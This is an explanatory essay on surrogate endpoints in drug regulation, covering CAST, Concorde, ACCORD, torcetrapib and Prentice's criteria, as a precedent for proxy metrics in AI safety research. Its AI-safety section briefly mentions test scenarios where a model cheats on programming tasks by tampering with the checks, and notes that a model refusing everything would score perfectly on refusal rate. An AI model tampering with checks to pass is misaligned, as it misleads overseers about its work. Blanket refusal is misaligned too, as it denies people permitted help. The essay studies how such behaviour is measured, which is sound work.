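# Surrogate endpoints in drug regulation as a precedent for proxy milestones in AI safety research

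## Surrogate endpoints, accelerated approval and proxy metrics in AI safety

A surrogate endpoint is a marker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that researchers measure in a drug trial in place of how patients feel, how well they function and how long they live. Researchers expect a change in the marker to predict a change in those outcomes. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 percent of new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

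Some of these markers proved reliable and others dangerously misleading, so medicine has had to work out how to check a marker, require better evidence later and withdraw an approval. Research on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has a similar problem. The harm is rare, years away or too dangerous to wait for, so researchers judge a safety technique by something they can measure quickly. Whether the drug regulators' experience can help them depends on the details of both fields, and the medical side is much older and better documented.

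### Outcomes and markers

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and people take a daily pill for it to avoid a stroke. The stroke is the clinical outcome, and the blood pressure reading is a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), a shared vocabulary for FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a clinical outcome as one that describes how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the clinical benefit without measuring it directly. Blood pressure is an established surrogate for stroke because, as FDA explains, many trials with a range of different drugs showed that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduced the risk of stroke.

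Surrogate endpoints are attractive mostly because they allow smaller and shorter trials. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of untreated patients have a stroke in a given year and that a new drug would cut this to 1.5 percent. By the standard formula for trial size, researchers who want an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference need nearly 11,000 patients in each of two groups, and they have to follow all of them for a year. If the same drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 10 points, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15, researchers need fewer than 40 patients per group to detect the change, which appears within weeks. A company would therefore much rather measure blood pressure, and the difference in trial size and length grows when the outcome is rarer or slower to appear.

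Surrogate endpoints are also used for an ethical reason. Once good drugs for high blood pressure exist, researchers cannot ethically give patients a placebo for years to count strokes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) makes this point about several established classes of drug.

But small, quick trials give doctors less information about rare or delayed side effects, as the FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). A company that measures only the marker therefore doesn't measure the benefit and may also miss some of the harm.

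### Three grades of surrogate

FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them, and the grade determines which kind of approval a marker can support.

A *candidate* surrogate endpoint is one that researchers are still evaluating, and it can't support approval of any kind. A close tie to the disease is not enough to move a marker out of this category. In FDA's example, a fever-reducing drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, but the drop in temperature doesn't predict the drug's effect on the infection.

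A *reasonably likely* surrogate endpoint has a strong biological or epidemiological case but too little clinical data to show that it predicts clinical benefit. It can support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition but requires it to prove the benefit later. In tuberculosis, FDA has accepted the disappearance of the bacteria from a patient's sputum. In Alzheimer's disease, it accepts a reduction in amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in patients' brains.

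A *validated* surrogate endpoint has both a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. It can support regular approval (which the FDA calls "traditional"), and the company then does not have to study the outcome further. Examples include blood pressure, LDL cholesterol for heart disease, and the amount of virus in the blood for HIV.

FDA describes the decision that a marker is reasonably likely to predict benefit as a judgment based on biological plausibility and the available data. The best support comes from studies of different treatments that improve the outcome, if bigger changes in the marker go with bigger improvements for patients. For full validation, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group generally wants several randomised trials that show this kind of link. It is not enough that patients with a worse marker do worse. Patients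 with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, but drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats raised the death rate.

A marker's grade also applies only to a particular use. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists blood pressure as acceptable for hypertension drugs whatever their mechanism. By contrast, a company can use bone density to test an osteoporosis drug in men only after showing that the drug prevents spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. If a marker supported an accelerated approval and later trials failed to find the expected benefit, FDA no longer accepts it for that use and leaves it out of the table.

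"Validated" is a regulator's classification, not a guarantee, and the science behind the grades is uneven. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the table covers more than 200 markers without indicating how strong the evidence for each one is. The memo also cites reviews suggesting that many markers with validated status lack sufficient evidence of a link to any clinical outcome.

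### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying with hardly any treatments and activists pressed FDA for earlier access to new ones. The activist Mark Harrington, in *On a Darkling Plain*, recounts how FDA approved the drug ddI in 1991 because it produced a small rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, before the final results could show whether the rise helped patients. FDA made this a general procedure the next year, proposing it in April and issuing the final rule in December as *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). Under the rule, a drug for a serious or life-threatening illness that offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments can go on sale once good trials show an effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit. If doubt remains about whether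 the surrogate predicts benefit, the company must run further trials, now known as confirmatory trials, to verify the benefit. If they do, the accelerated approval becomes a regular one, a step known as conversion. If they fail to verify the benefit, or the company does not pursue them with due diligence, FDA may withdraw the drug by a faster procedure than usual. Congress wrote the pathway into law in 1997 and has since tightened it.

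One of the 54 comments FDA received on the rule called for the plainer name "conditional approval". Another argued that a marker is only a hypothesis unless there is compelling evidence that changing it with a drug reliably leads to better outcomes, and that the rule would substitute belief for evidence. FDA replied that the legal standard had not changed, because companies still needed adequate, well-controlled trials to establish an "effect", which here meant an effect on the marker. It conceded that the marker might have no causal connection to the outcome, or that the drug might bring less benefit and more harm than expected, which only large, long trials would reveal.

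The commenter's reasoning seems stronger here. Good trials can establish beyond doubt that a drug changes a marker and still leave it uncertain whether the change helps patients. Relying on the marker is defensible when a later trial follows and there is a real prospect of withdrawal if the drug fails it. The early AIDS drugs showed how much these safeguards mattered. Drugs of the same class had similar effects on CD4 counts but different clinical results, and in Harrington's judgement the benefits of ddI were short-lived and those of ddC nonexistent.

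### The vocabulary of trials

Much of the evidence on surrogates comes from cancer medicine, which uses a few recurring terms. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or to a control group, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. A *hazard ratio* is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 0.75 for death means that treated patients died at three quarters of the control group's rate, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. *Overall survival* is the time from joining a trial to death from any cause, while *progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

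Overall survival is a true clinical outcome, and it usually takes the longest to measure of the three cancer measures. Progression-free survival can be measured sooner because tumours tend to grow before patients die. Response rate can be measured sooner still, and without a control group, because few tumours shrink on their own.

Cancer drug approvals increasingly rest on endpoints that can be measured quickly. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study in which Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. Trials with overall survival as the main endpoint supported 40 percent of approvals in the first five years and 18.7 percent in the last five. The share supported by trials with response rate as the main endpoint rose from 10 percent to 42.6 percent. Shkabari's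 team was most worried that, in recent years, most approvals based on a surrogate were regular ones, without the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval would have required. The system is designed to pair validated markers with regular approval and weaker markers with accelerated approval, but practice in oncology does not closely follow that design.

### Proxy metrics in AI safety research

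AI safety has no regulator's glossary, but its researchers use many proxy metrics. A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome, which here is how an AI system behaves in real use.

The most direct proxy metric is the misbehaviour rate on a test set. Researchers write scenarios in which a model could do something wrong, such as cheating on a programming task by tampering with the checks, and count the share in which it does. They use this rate as a proxy for how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Rare failures are hard to measure this way, just as strokes are in drug trials. A model that gets through 1,000 scenarios without failing could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence, fail in up to about 3 of every 1,000 similar cases, which is a lot for a system with millions of users. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use.

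A reconstruction score is further removed from anything a user would notice. It comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One common tool there, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that takes a snapshot of the model's internal activity, rewrites it as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the snapshot from those features alone. If *x* is the original activity, *x̂* the rebuilt version and *x̄* the average activity, a typical score is

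1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

summed over many snapshots. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means a copy no better than using the average every time. What researchers want to know is whether the features are the ones the model really works with, and beyond that whether an engineer who reads them could catch or correct dangerous behaviour. That makes two steps from the metric to the outcome, and the score measures neither of them.

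The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that a model declines to carry out. It is a proxy for how little the model would help someone who intends harm after its public release. Such a person will rephrase a request or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and the list may include neither tactic. A model that refused everything would also score 100 percent, so the refusal rate means little unless researchers also test harmless requests.

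These numbers matter because people act on them. A funder might renew a grant once a team gets a misbehaviour rate below 1 percent, or a company might adopt a training method because it raised the refusal rate. A target value that earns a project credit in this way is a *proxy milestone*, and it does roughly the job that an endpoint does in a drug application. Lined up side by side, the two fields look like this:

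| Drug regulation | AI safety research |
|---|---|
| Drug | Safety technique |
| Marker (blood pressure) | Metric (refusal rate) |
| Patient outcome (stroke) | Behaviour in real use (help given to someone planning harm) |
| Approval | Research credit (funding, publication, adoption) |
| Withdrawal of approval | Loss of that credit |

The match is a hypothesis, and evidence could disprove any row of it. The bottom two rows look the weakest. FDA is a single agency with the legal power to grant and withdraw approval, whereas research credit comes from many funders, reviewers and companies, none of which can revoke what the others gave. In the draft guidance, FDA also rules out accelerated approval where an adequate trial to verify the benefit would be infeasible. If nobody can run such a trial for the AI harms that people fear most, then by FDA's own standard the pathway would not be available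 for those harms.

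## Randomised trials that tested a marker against patient outcomes

The most direct way to check a marker is to give half of a group of patients a treatment that improves it, then count heart attacks, strokes or deaths in both halves. Such trials are slow and expensive, which limits their number. The best known is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested the heart rhythm drugs mentioned earlier.

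### The case for suppressing extra heartbeats

Hospitals began to monitor heart rhythm continuously in the late 1960s and found that many people recovering from a heart attack had extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually from ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent these deaths. According to the review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they treated extra beats in hospital patients for two decades without evidence that the treatment helped.

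The doctors' reasoning was better than it looks in hindsight. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015), a philosophy thesis on commercial influence in medicine, defends them against the charge that they confused correlation with causation. Researchers had considered whether heart damage might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, but the link persisted after they allowed for damage. Some patients had died while wearing portable monitors, and the recordings showed that an extra beat occasionally set off the fatal rhythm. In the laboratory, the drugs often stopped doctors from triggering a dangerous rhythm electrically. Every step of the argument had some support except the last, that patients who took the drugs would live longer.

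There were also warnings that the drugs could do harm. Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who set out the hypothesis in a 1978 lecture, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment, because the drugs could disturb the heart's rhythm. Studies from the early 1980s found that in roughly 11 percent of patients, the drugs could bring on a cardiac arrest that was unusually hard to reverse. A British group under the cardiologist John Hampton had even clearer evidence of harm in 1980, as Sensible Medicine recounts. In a small randomised trial, a similar drug called lorcainide suppressed the abnormal rhythms, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one in the placebo group. Hampton's group did not publish the result until 1993.

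FDA nevertheless accepted suppression of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Holman's account of the conference that settled the matter. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had support from several drug companies, most speakers favoured the marker, and some FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit. Holman relies heavily on a single book, *Deadly Medicine*, for this history, so his account of people's motives deserves some caution.

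*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the antiarrhythmic drugs encainide or flecainide in April 1989. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors were also giving them to people whose extra beats caused no symptoms.

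### How CAST tested the belief

The NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients in 1982 to test whether such a trial was feasible. According to the registry entry reproduced by Veeva, the pilot was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling in 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Most had a weakened heart.

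Before randomisation, every patient openly took one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while doctors looked for one that suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats. Extra beats had to fall by at least 80 percent, and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 (three quarters) had passed it. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Epstein, Bigger and colleagues, 1991) describes a separate substudy for patients whose extra beats the drugs had only partly suppressed.

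This step made CAST an unusually clean test of whether keeping the extra beats suppressed would help these patients survive. The drugs had already suppressed the extra beats in everyone in the main comparison, including the people who then went on to placebo. A poor result therefore couldn't be explained by the drugs failing to move the marker enough in many of the patients, as it might be in an ordinary trial.

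In April 1989 the trial's safety board found from interim data, to its surprise, that the drugs were increasing deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs.

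The final count in 1991 was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after a mean follow-up of 10 months (Journal Watch, 1991). The death rates were 8.3 and 3.5 percent, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors were trying to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have seen little wrong. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) points out that manufacturers already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, with no indication of the danger. When someone with a damaged heart dies suddenly, the obvious explanation is the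 damaged heart, so it takes a control group to show that too many such patients are dying.

Pratt and Moye also noticed that rhythm-related deaths in the placebo group were unusually rare, about as rare as in earlier trials among heart attack survivors with no extra beats. A plausible reason is that people whose extra beats respond well to a drug are healthier to begin with. David Rind, who trained as a doctor in the 1980s, raised the same possibility about a related practice. He recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that cardiologists tried drugs on patients until one suppressed the abnormal rhythm in a laboratory test, and defended this by pointing out that patients who responded lived much longer than those who didn't. Rind asked how they knew the test wasn't just picking out people who would have lived longer anyway. The CAST placebo group lends some support to his doubt, because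 it consisted entirely of responders who then stopped taking the drug, and they did well.

### Moricizine and CAST-II

Interim results showed no clear excess of deaths with moricizine, so the investigators continued the trial with that drug alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk. They also allowed a higher dose and, most importantly in hindsight, added a placebo group to the opening phase.

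During the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it. The investigators stopped the trial early, in August 1991, partly because of these events and partly because they calculated a less than 8 percent chance that continuing the trial would show a survival benefit from moricizine. For the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythm on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

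Under the original CAST design, the investigators could not have attributed those early deaths to the drug, because everyone took a drug during the opening phase. Holman reports that 41 of the first 91 deaths in the first trial occurred in the opening two weeks, and the investigators left them out of the analysis. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 41 the drugs killed and how many would have died anyway so soon after a heart attack. The published figures may therefore understate the harm.

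Encainide and flecainide caused excess deaths throughout follow-up, whereas the harm from moricizine was clearest in the first two weeks. A short trial might have detected the harm from moricizine but missed much of the harm from the other two drugs.

### The objection that a placebo was unethical

Ethical objections nearly stopped CAST. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and NIH official, writes in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors considered the trial unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked. Van De Graaff (2009), in *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, recalls that some prominent cardiologists called it malpractice to withhold the drugs from heart attack patients with frequent extra heartbeats.

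The investigators selected patients who responded to a drug and then took it away from half of them. This would have been a serious objection if the drugs were known to save lives, but the trial was run to find out whether they did. The same objection is sound for high blood pressure drugs only because earlier trials had shown that they prevent strokes. Cardiologists shared a strong belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would help, but they had no such evidence, and the patients given the placebo fared better.

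Refusing to randomise also meant that nobody was learning from what happened to the hundreds of thousands of people who were taking the drugs anyway, because there was no control group. Supporters of the refusal tended to overlook this.

### CD4 counts and early zidovudine

Encainide and flecainide harmed patients. A marker can also improve without patients doing any better, which is roughly what happened with CD4 counts in the Concorde trial.

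Zidovudine (AZT), the first approved drug for AIDS, had prolonged the lives of people who were already ill. The question in the late 1980s was whether people with HIV should start it before they had symptoms. One American trial had stopped after about a year because treated patients were progressing to AIDS more slowly. The Concorde trial, run in Britain, Ireland and France, followed people for longer. Its investigators randomly assigned 1,749 symptom-free people either to start zidovudine immediately or to wait until they developed symptoms. A later protocol change also allowed people in the second group to start if their CD4 counts stayed low.

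CD4 counts rose in the immediate group and fell in the deferred group. Within three months the gap between the groups was about 30 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, and it persisted for up to three years. Yet in the results published in 1994, three-year survival was 92 percent with immediate treatment and 94 percent with deferred, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both groups, 18 percent had developed AIDS or died by three years. The investigators concluded that researchers should not use CD4 counts uncritically as a surrogate for long-term benefit.

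Concorde was a less severe test of its marker than CAST. Many people in the deferred group eventually took zidovudine, so the trial compared earlier with later treatment rather than treatment with no treatment. A gap of 30 cells is also small for people who mostly began with several hundred. The result still counts against the marker, because the doctors who wanted to treat early were relying on changes of about this size. CD4 counts remained useful for prognosis, since people with low counts did become ill sooner, but doctors could learn little from them about whether zidovudine was helping.

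### Blood sugar in type 2 diabetes

The usual marker in diabetes is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin in the blood with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The Society for Clinical Trials (2024) lists it among the surrogates that have been invaluable in research. People with higher HbA1c have more heart attacks, so lowering it towards the level of people without diabetes seemed reasonable.

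The ACCORD trial in the United States and Canada tested this in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 percent in the intensive group and between 7.0 and 7.9 percent in the standard group. Within a year the typical levels were 6.4 and 7.5 percent, so treatment changed the marker much as planned. In February 2008, after an average of three and a half years, the investigators ended the intensive treatment because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46.

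That interval barely excludes no effect, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than in CAST. ADVANCE, a trial of similar size published at the same time, also used intensive treatment to lower HbA1c, though by less, and its investigators found no increase in deaths. ACCORD tested a target rather than a particular drug. Doctors used various combinations of insulin and pills to reach it, and the intensive group had about three times as many episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help. The trial doesn't show whether the problem was low blood sugar, one of the drugs or something else about the regimen.

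The intensive group did better on some outcomes. Fewer of them had non-fatal heart attacks, and a later analysis found that damage to the retina had worsened in 7.3 percent of them after four years, against 10.4 percent of the standard group. A doctor who used HbA1c to predict the effects of intensive treatment would have been right about patients' eyes but wrong about their survival. So it makes little sense to call HbA1c a good or bad surrogate without naming the outcome.

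### Torcetrapib and the statins

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. People with a lot of it in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with a lot of it in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. Companies have therefore developed drugs to lower LDL cholesterol and drugs to raise HDL cholesterol.

Pfizer designed torcetrapib to raise HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had improved both markers, raising HDL by 72 percent and lowering LDL by 25 percent. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more people were dying on torcetrapib than without it. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without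 it, a hazard ratio of 1.58. Major cardiovascular events also rose, with a hazard ratio of 1.25.

Statins, the class that includes atorvastatin, went through the same kind of test with the opposite result. In the early 1990s, researchers still disagreed about whether lowering cholesterol saved lives. An older drug, clofibrate, had prevented some heart attacks in a large trial, but more people had died while taking it. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S) enrolled 4,444 people with heart disease and raised cholesterol and gave half of them simvastatin. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 35 percent. After a median of 5.4 years, 182 people on simvastatin had died, against 256 on placebo, a 30 percent reduction in the risk of death. Coronary heart disease caused 111 deaths on simvastatin and 189 on placebo. Deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, a major concern after the clofibrate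 trial, hardly differed between the groups.

Why did one cholesterol drug save lives while the other cost them? The tempting answer is that LDL is a good marker and HDL a bad one. Later trials of drugs in torcetrapib's class give that answer some support:

- Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30 percent and hardly changed LDL. It had no effect on cardiovascular events in 15,871 patients.
- Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by about 30 percent. It also had no effect, in 12,092 patients followed for a little over two years.
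- Anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9 percent in 30,449 patients over about four years. The accompanying fall in LDL and similar particles could account for a benefit of that size.

Raising HDL in this way seems to do little or nothing for patients, but that can't fully explain the result, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL. A regulator who looked only at LDL, the marker with the much better record, would have expected the drug to prevent heart attacks. Some other effect of the drug must have outweighed any benefit from lower LDL. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, but the investigators couldn't establish that either change caused the deaths.

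LDL has the better record because drugs that lower it in different ways have also prevented heart attacks. Other statins confirmed the 4S result, and in 2015 a trial of more than 18,000 patients found a small further benefit from ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol from food. This is good evidence that LDL contributes to heart disease. It makes the next LDL-lowering drug more likely to help patients, but it doesn't show what else that drug does in the body. 4S had measured simvastatin's overall effect on survival, but no trial had done this for torcetrapib before ILLUMINATE.

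### How far a single trial reaches

CAST showed that encainide and flecainide increase deaths among heart attack survivors with mild or symptomless extra heartbeats, even when the drugs suppress those beats. Extra beats still help to identify patients at higher risk, but doctors cannot infer from CAST how another drug that suppresses them will affect patients.

Beta blockers improve survival after a heart attack, though Maloney notes that this seems to have nothing to do with suppressing extra beats. Amiodarone suppressed abnormal rhythms in a trial of patients with heart failure but had no clear effect on survival. The drug d-sotalol acts on a different electrical current in the heart from the CAST drugs, so there was some reason to hope it would be safer. Investigators tested it in a similar group of patients and stopped the trial early because 5.0 percent of those on the drug had died,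 compared with 3.1 percent on placebo (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

People have concluded both too much and too little from CAST. Two drug companies' marketing shows the second mistake. The CAST investigators had warned doctors not to move patients from encainide or flecainide to a related drug, but Holman reports that the makers of Mexitil, a rhythm drug the trial had not included, sent thousands of doctors a dosing schedule for making that switch. Mexitil's sales rose 45 percent in the year after the results came out. Another company advertised that there was no conclusive evidence against all the drugs in flecainide's subclass. This was true only because nobody had tested them all, so it gave doctors no reason to think the untested ones were safe.

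The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the CAST result too broadly, to patients with many other heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harms them. Lane and Tinker note that fewer than a third of CAST patients were taking beta blockers, a low share by current standards, so even today's heart attack survivors differ somewhat from the trial's patients.

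Whether early HIV treatment helps patients can depend on the drugs used. Two decades after Concorde, the START trial tested again whether symptom-free people should begin treatment early, using modern drug combinations in 4,685 participants with CD4 counts above 500. In the results published in 2015, 42 people in the immediate-treatment group had died or become seriously ill, compared with 96 in the group that waited.

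## The theory of when a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Simvastatin and torcetrapib both lowered LDL cholesterol, but simvastatin reduced deaths and torcetrapib increased them. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have identified most of the assumptions about a disease, a drug and a marker that are needed to infer the outcome from the marker. The most important assumption concerns the drug's effects other than changing the marker, and nobody can check it without measuring the outcome.

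### Where the marker sits on the causal path

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) classifies the ways a marker can fail, using diagrams that place the marker and the drug on the causal path from disease to outcome. Fleming, a biostatistician, later explained the diagrams with examples in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

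In the simplest diagram, the disease causes both the marker and the outcome, but the marker is not on the path between them. Changing the marker then does nothing for the patient. For example, pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if their CD4 counts are low. But Fleming said that raising the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, has no effect on transmission, because the CD4 count plays no part in how the virus passes to the child.

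The disease may also cause the outcome by several paths, of which the drug blocks only one. If the marker lies on the blocked path, a trial of the marker will exaggerate the benefit, because the disease continues to do damage by the other paths. If the drug works by a path that bypasses the marker, the trial will miss the benefit. This nearly happened with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that makes children prone to serious infections. Researchers considered judging the drug gamma-interferon by whether it helped the children's cells kill bacteria, partly because they did not want to give half the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this marker might mislead them, so they ran a placebo trial. The drug cut serious infections by 70 percent but had no effect on the marker.

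Finally, the drug may affect the outcome by a path unrelated to the disease. Fleming put the CAST drugs in this category, along with high doses of epoetin, which raises the haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) to treat the anaemia that comes with kidney failure. In a trial that compared high and standard doses, every 10-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by almost 10 points, so Fleming would have expected it to reduce deaths by at least a quarter. Instead, deaths were 30 percent higher with the high dose, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

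A drug can do several of these things at once, and a trial measures only their combined effect. Fleming imagined a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent, exactly as its effect on HbA1c would predict. The drug might still have a hidden benefit and a hidden harm that cancel out. The match would then be a poor guide to the next drug, which might have the same harm without the benefit.

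### Prentice's criteria

The diagrams help people think about a marker, but they don't provide a criterion for judging it. Ross Prentice, a biostatistician in Seattle, had already proposed one in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The paper defined a surrogate as a variable for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on this variable" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the outcome". The definition concerns only whether there is an effect. Prentice thought a requirement about its size would be much harder to apply.

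He then gave criteria that researchers could check in data. Write *Z* for the treatment group, *S* for the marker and *T* for the outcome. In the simpler version for a yes-or-no outcome, the two main criteria are:

- The marker predicts the outcome: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
- Among patients with the same marker value, the outcome does not depend on treatment: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Almost any plausible marker predicts the outcome, but the requirement that the outcome not depend on treatment among patients with the same marker value is much harder to meet. In a blood pressure trial, for example, patients whose systolic reading is 140 after treatment must have strokes at the same rate whether they received the drug or placebo, and the same must hold at every other reading.

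The reason for the requirement is visible in a line of algebra. The risk in each treatment group is an average over the marker values in that group:

P(*T* | *Z*) = Σ P(*T* | *S* = *s*, *Z*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*)

If the outcome is independent of treatment once the marker is known, *Z* drops out of the first factor. The treatment can then change the risk only by changing how many patients have each marker value, so a drug that doesn't affect the marker can't affect the outcome.

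The reverse inference, from a change in the marker to a change in the outcome, is less secure. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives a counterexample with 500 patients in each group and a marker with three levels. The risk of the outcome is 20, 50 and 80 percent at the three levels, whichever treatment the patient gets. The control group has 50, 300 and 150 patients at those levels, and the treated group has 150, 100 and 250. Treatment has a large effect on the marker, moving patients from the middle level to both extremes, yet 280 patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice had noticed that effects could cancel in this way and excluded such cases with an assumption he thought would usually be harmless. This cancellation can't happen when the marker has only two values.

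His main example shows how hard the independence criterion is to meet. Trials of breast cancer screening take many years because they count deaths, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that, after the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

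Assuming that the criterion holds is tempting because the gains can be large. In *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, Begg and Leung criticise a plan by Day and Duffy to compare screening schedules using predictors of mortality recorded at diagnosis. Day and Duffy calculated that the trial would need much less follow-up and yield more information about the effect on mortality. The extra information comes from the assumption, so if screening affects survival in a way the predictors miss, the trial will give a precise but wrong estimate.

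Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which improved participants' blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering risk factors may take years to have a benefit and may never undo earlier damage. A patient whose blood pressure was lowered to 140 by a drug may therefore be worse off than one whose pressure was never above 140.

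### Why one trial rarely settles the matter

To validate a marker by Prentice's main criterion, researchers have to show that treatment makes no difference to the outcome among patients with the same marker value. A trial can provide evidence of a difference, but a trial that finds none may have had too few patients to detect one.

Buyse and Molenberghs used data from a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate marker was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon made both losses more common. Among patients without the early loss, 9 of 65 on placebo (14 percent) and 9 of 40 on interferon (23 percent) later had the outcome. Among patients with the early loss, 79 percent on placebo and 81 percent on interferon did.

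Neither difference is statistically significant, so an ordinary test gives no reason to reject the marker. But a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference among patients without the early loss runs from 7 points fewer on interferon to 24 points more. The data are equally compatible with Prentice's criterion and with a serious harm that the marker misses. This was also an easy case, since the marker was nearly the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier.

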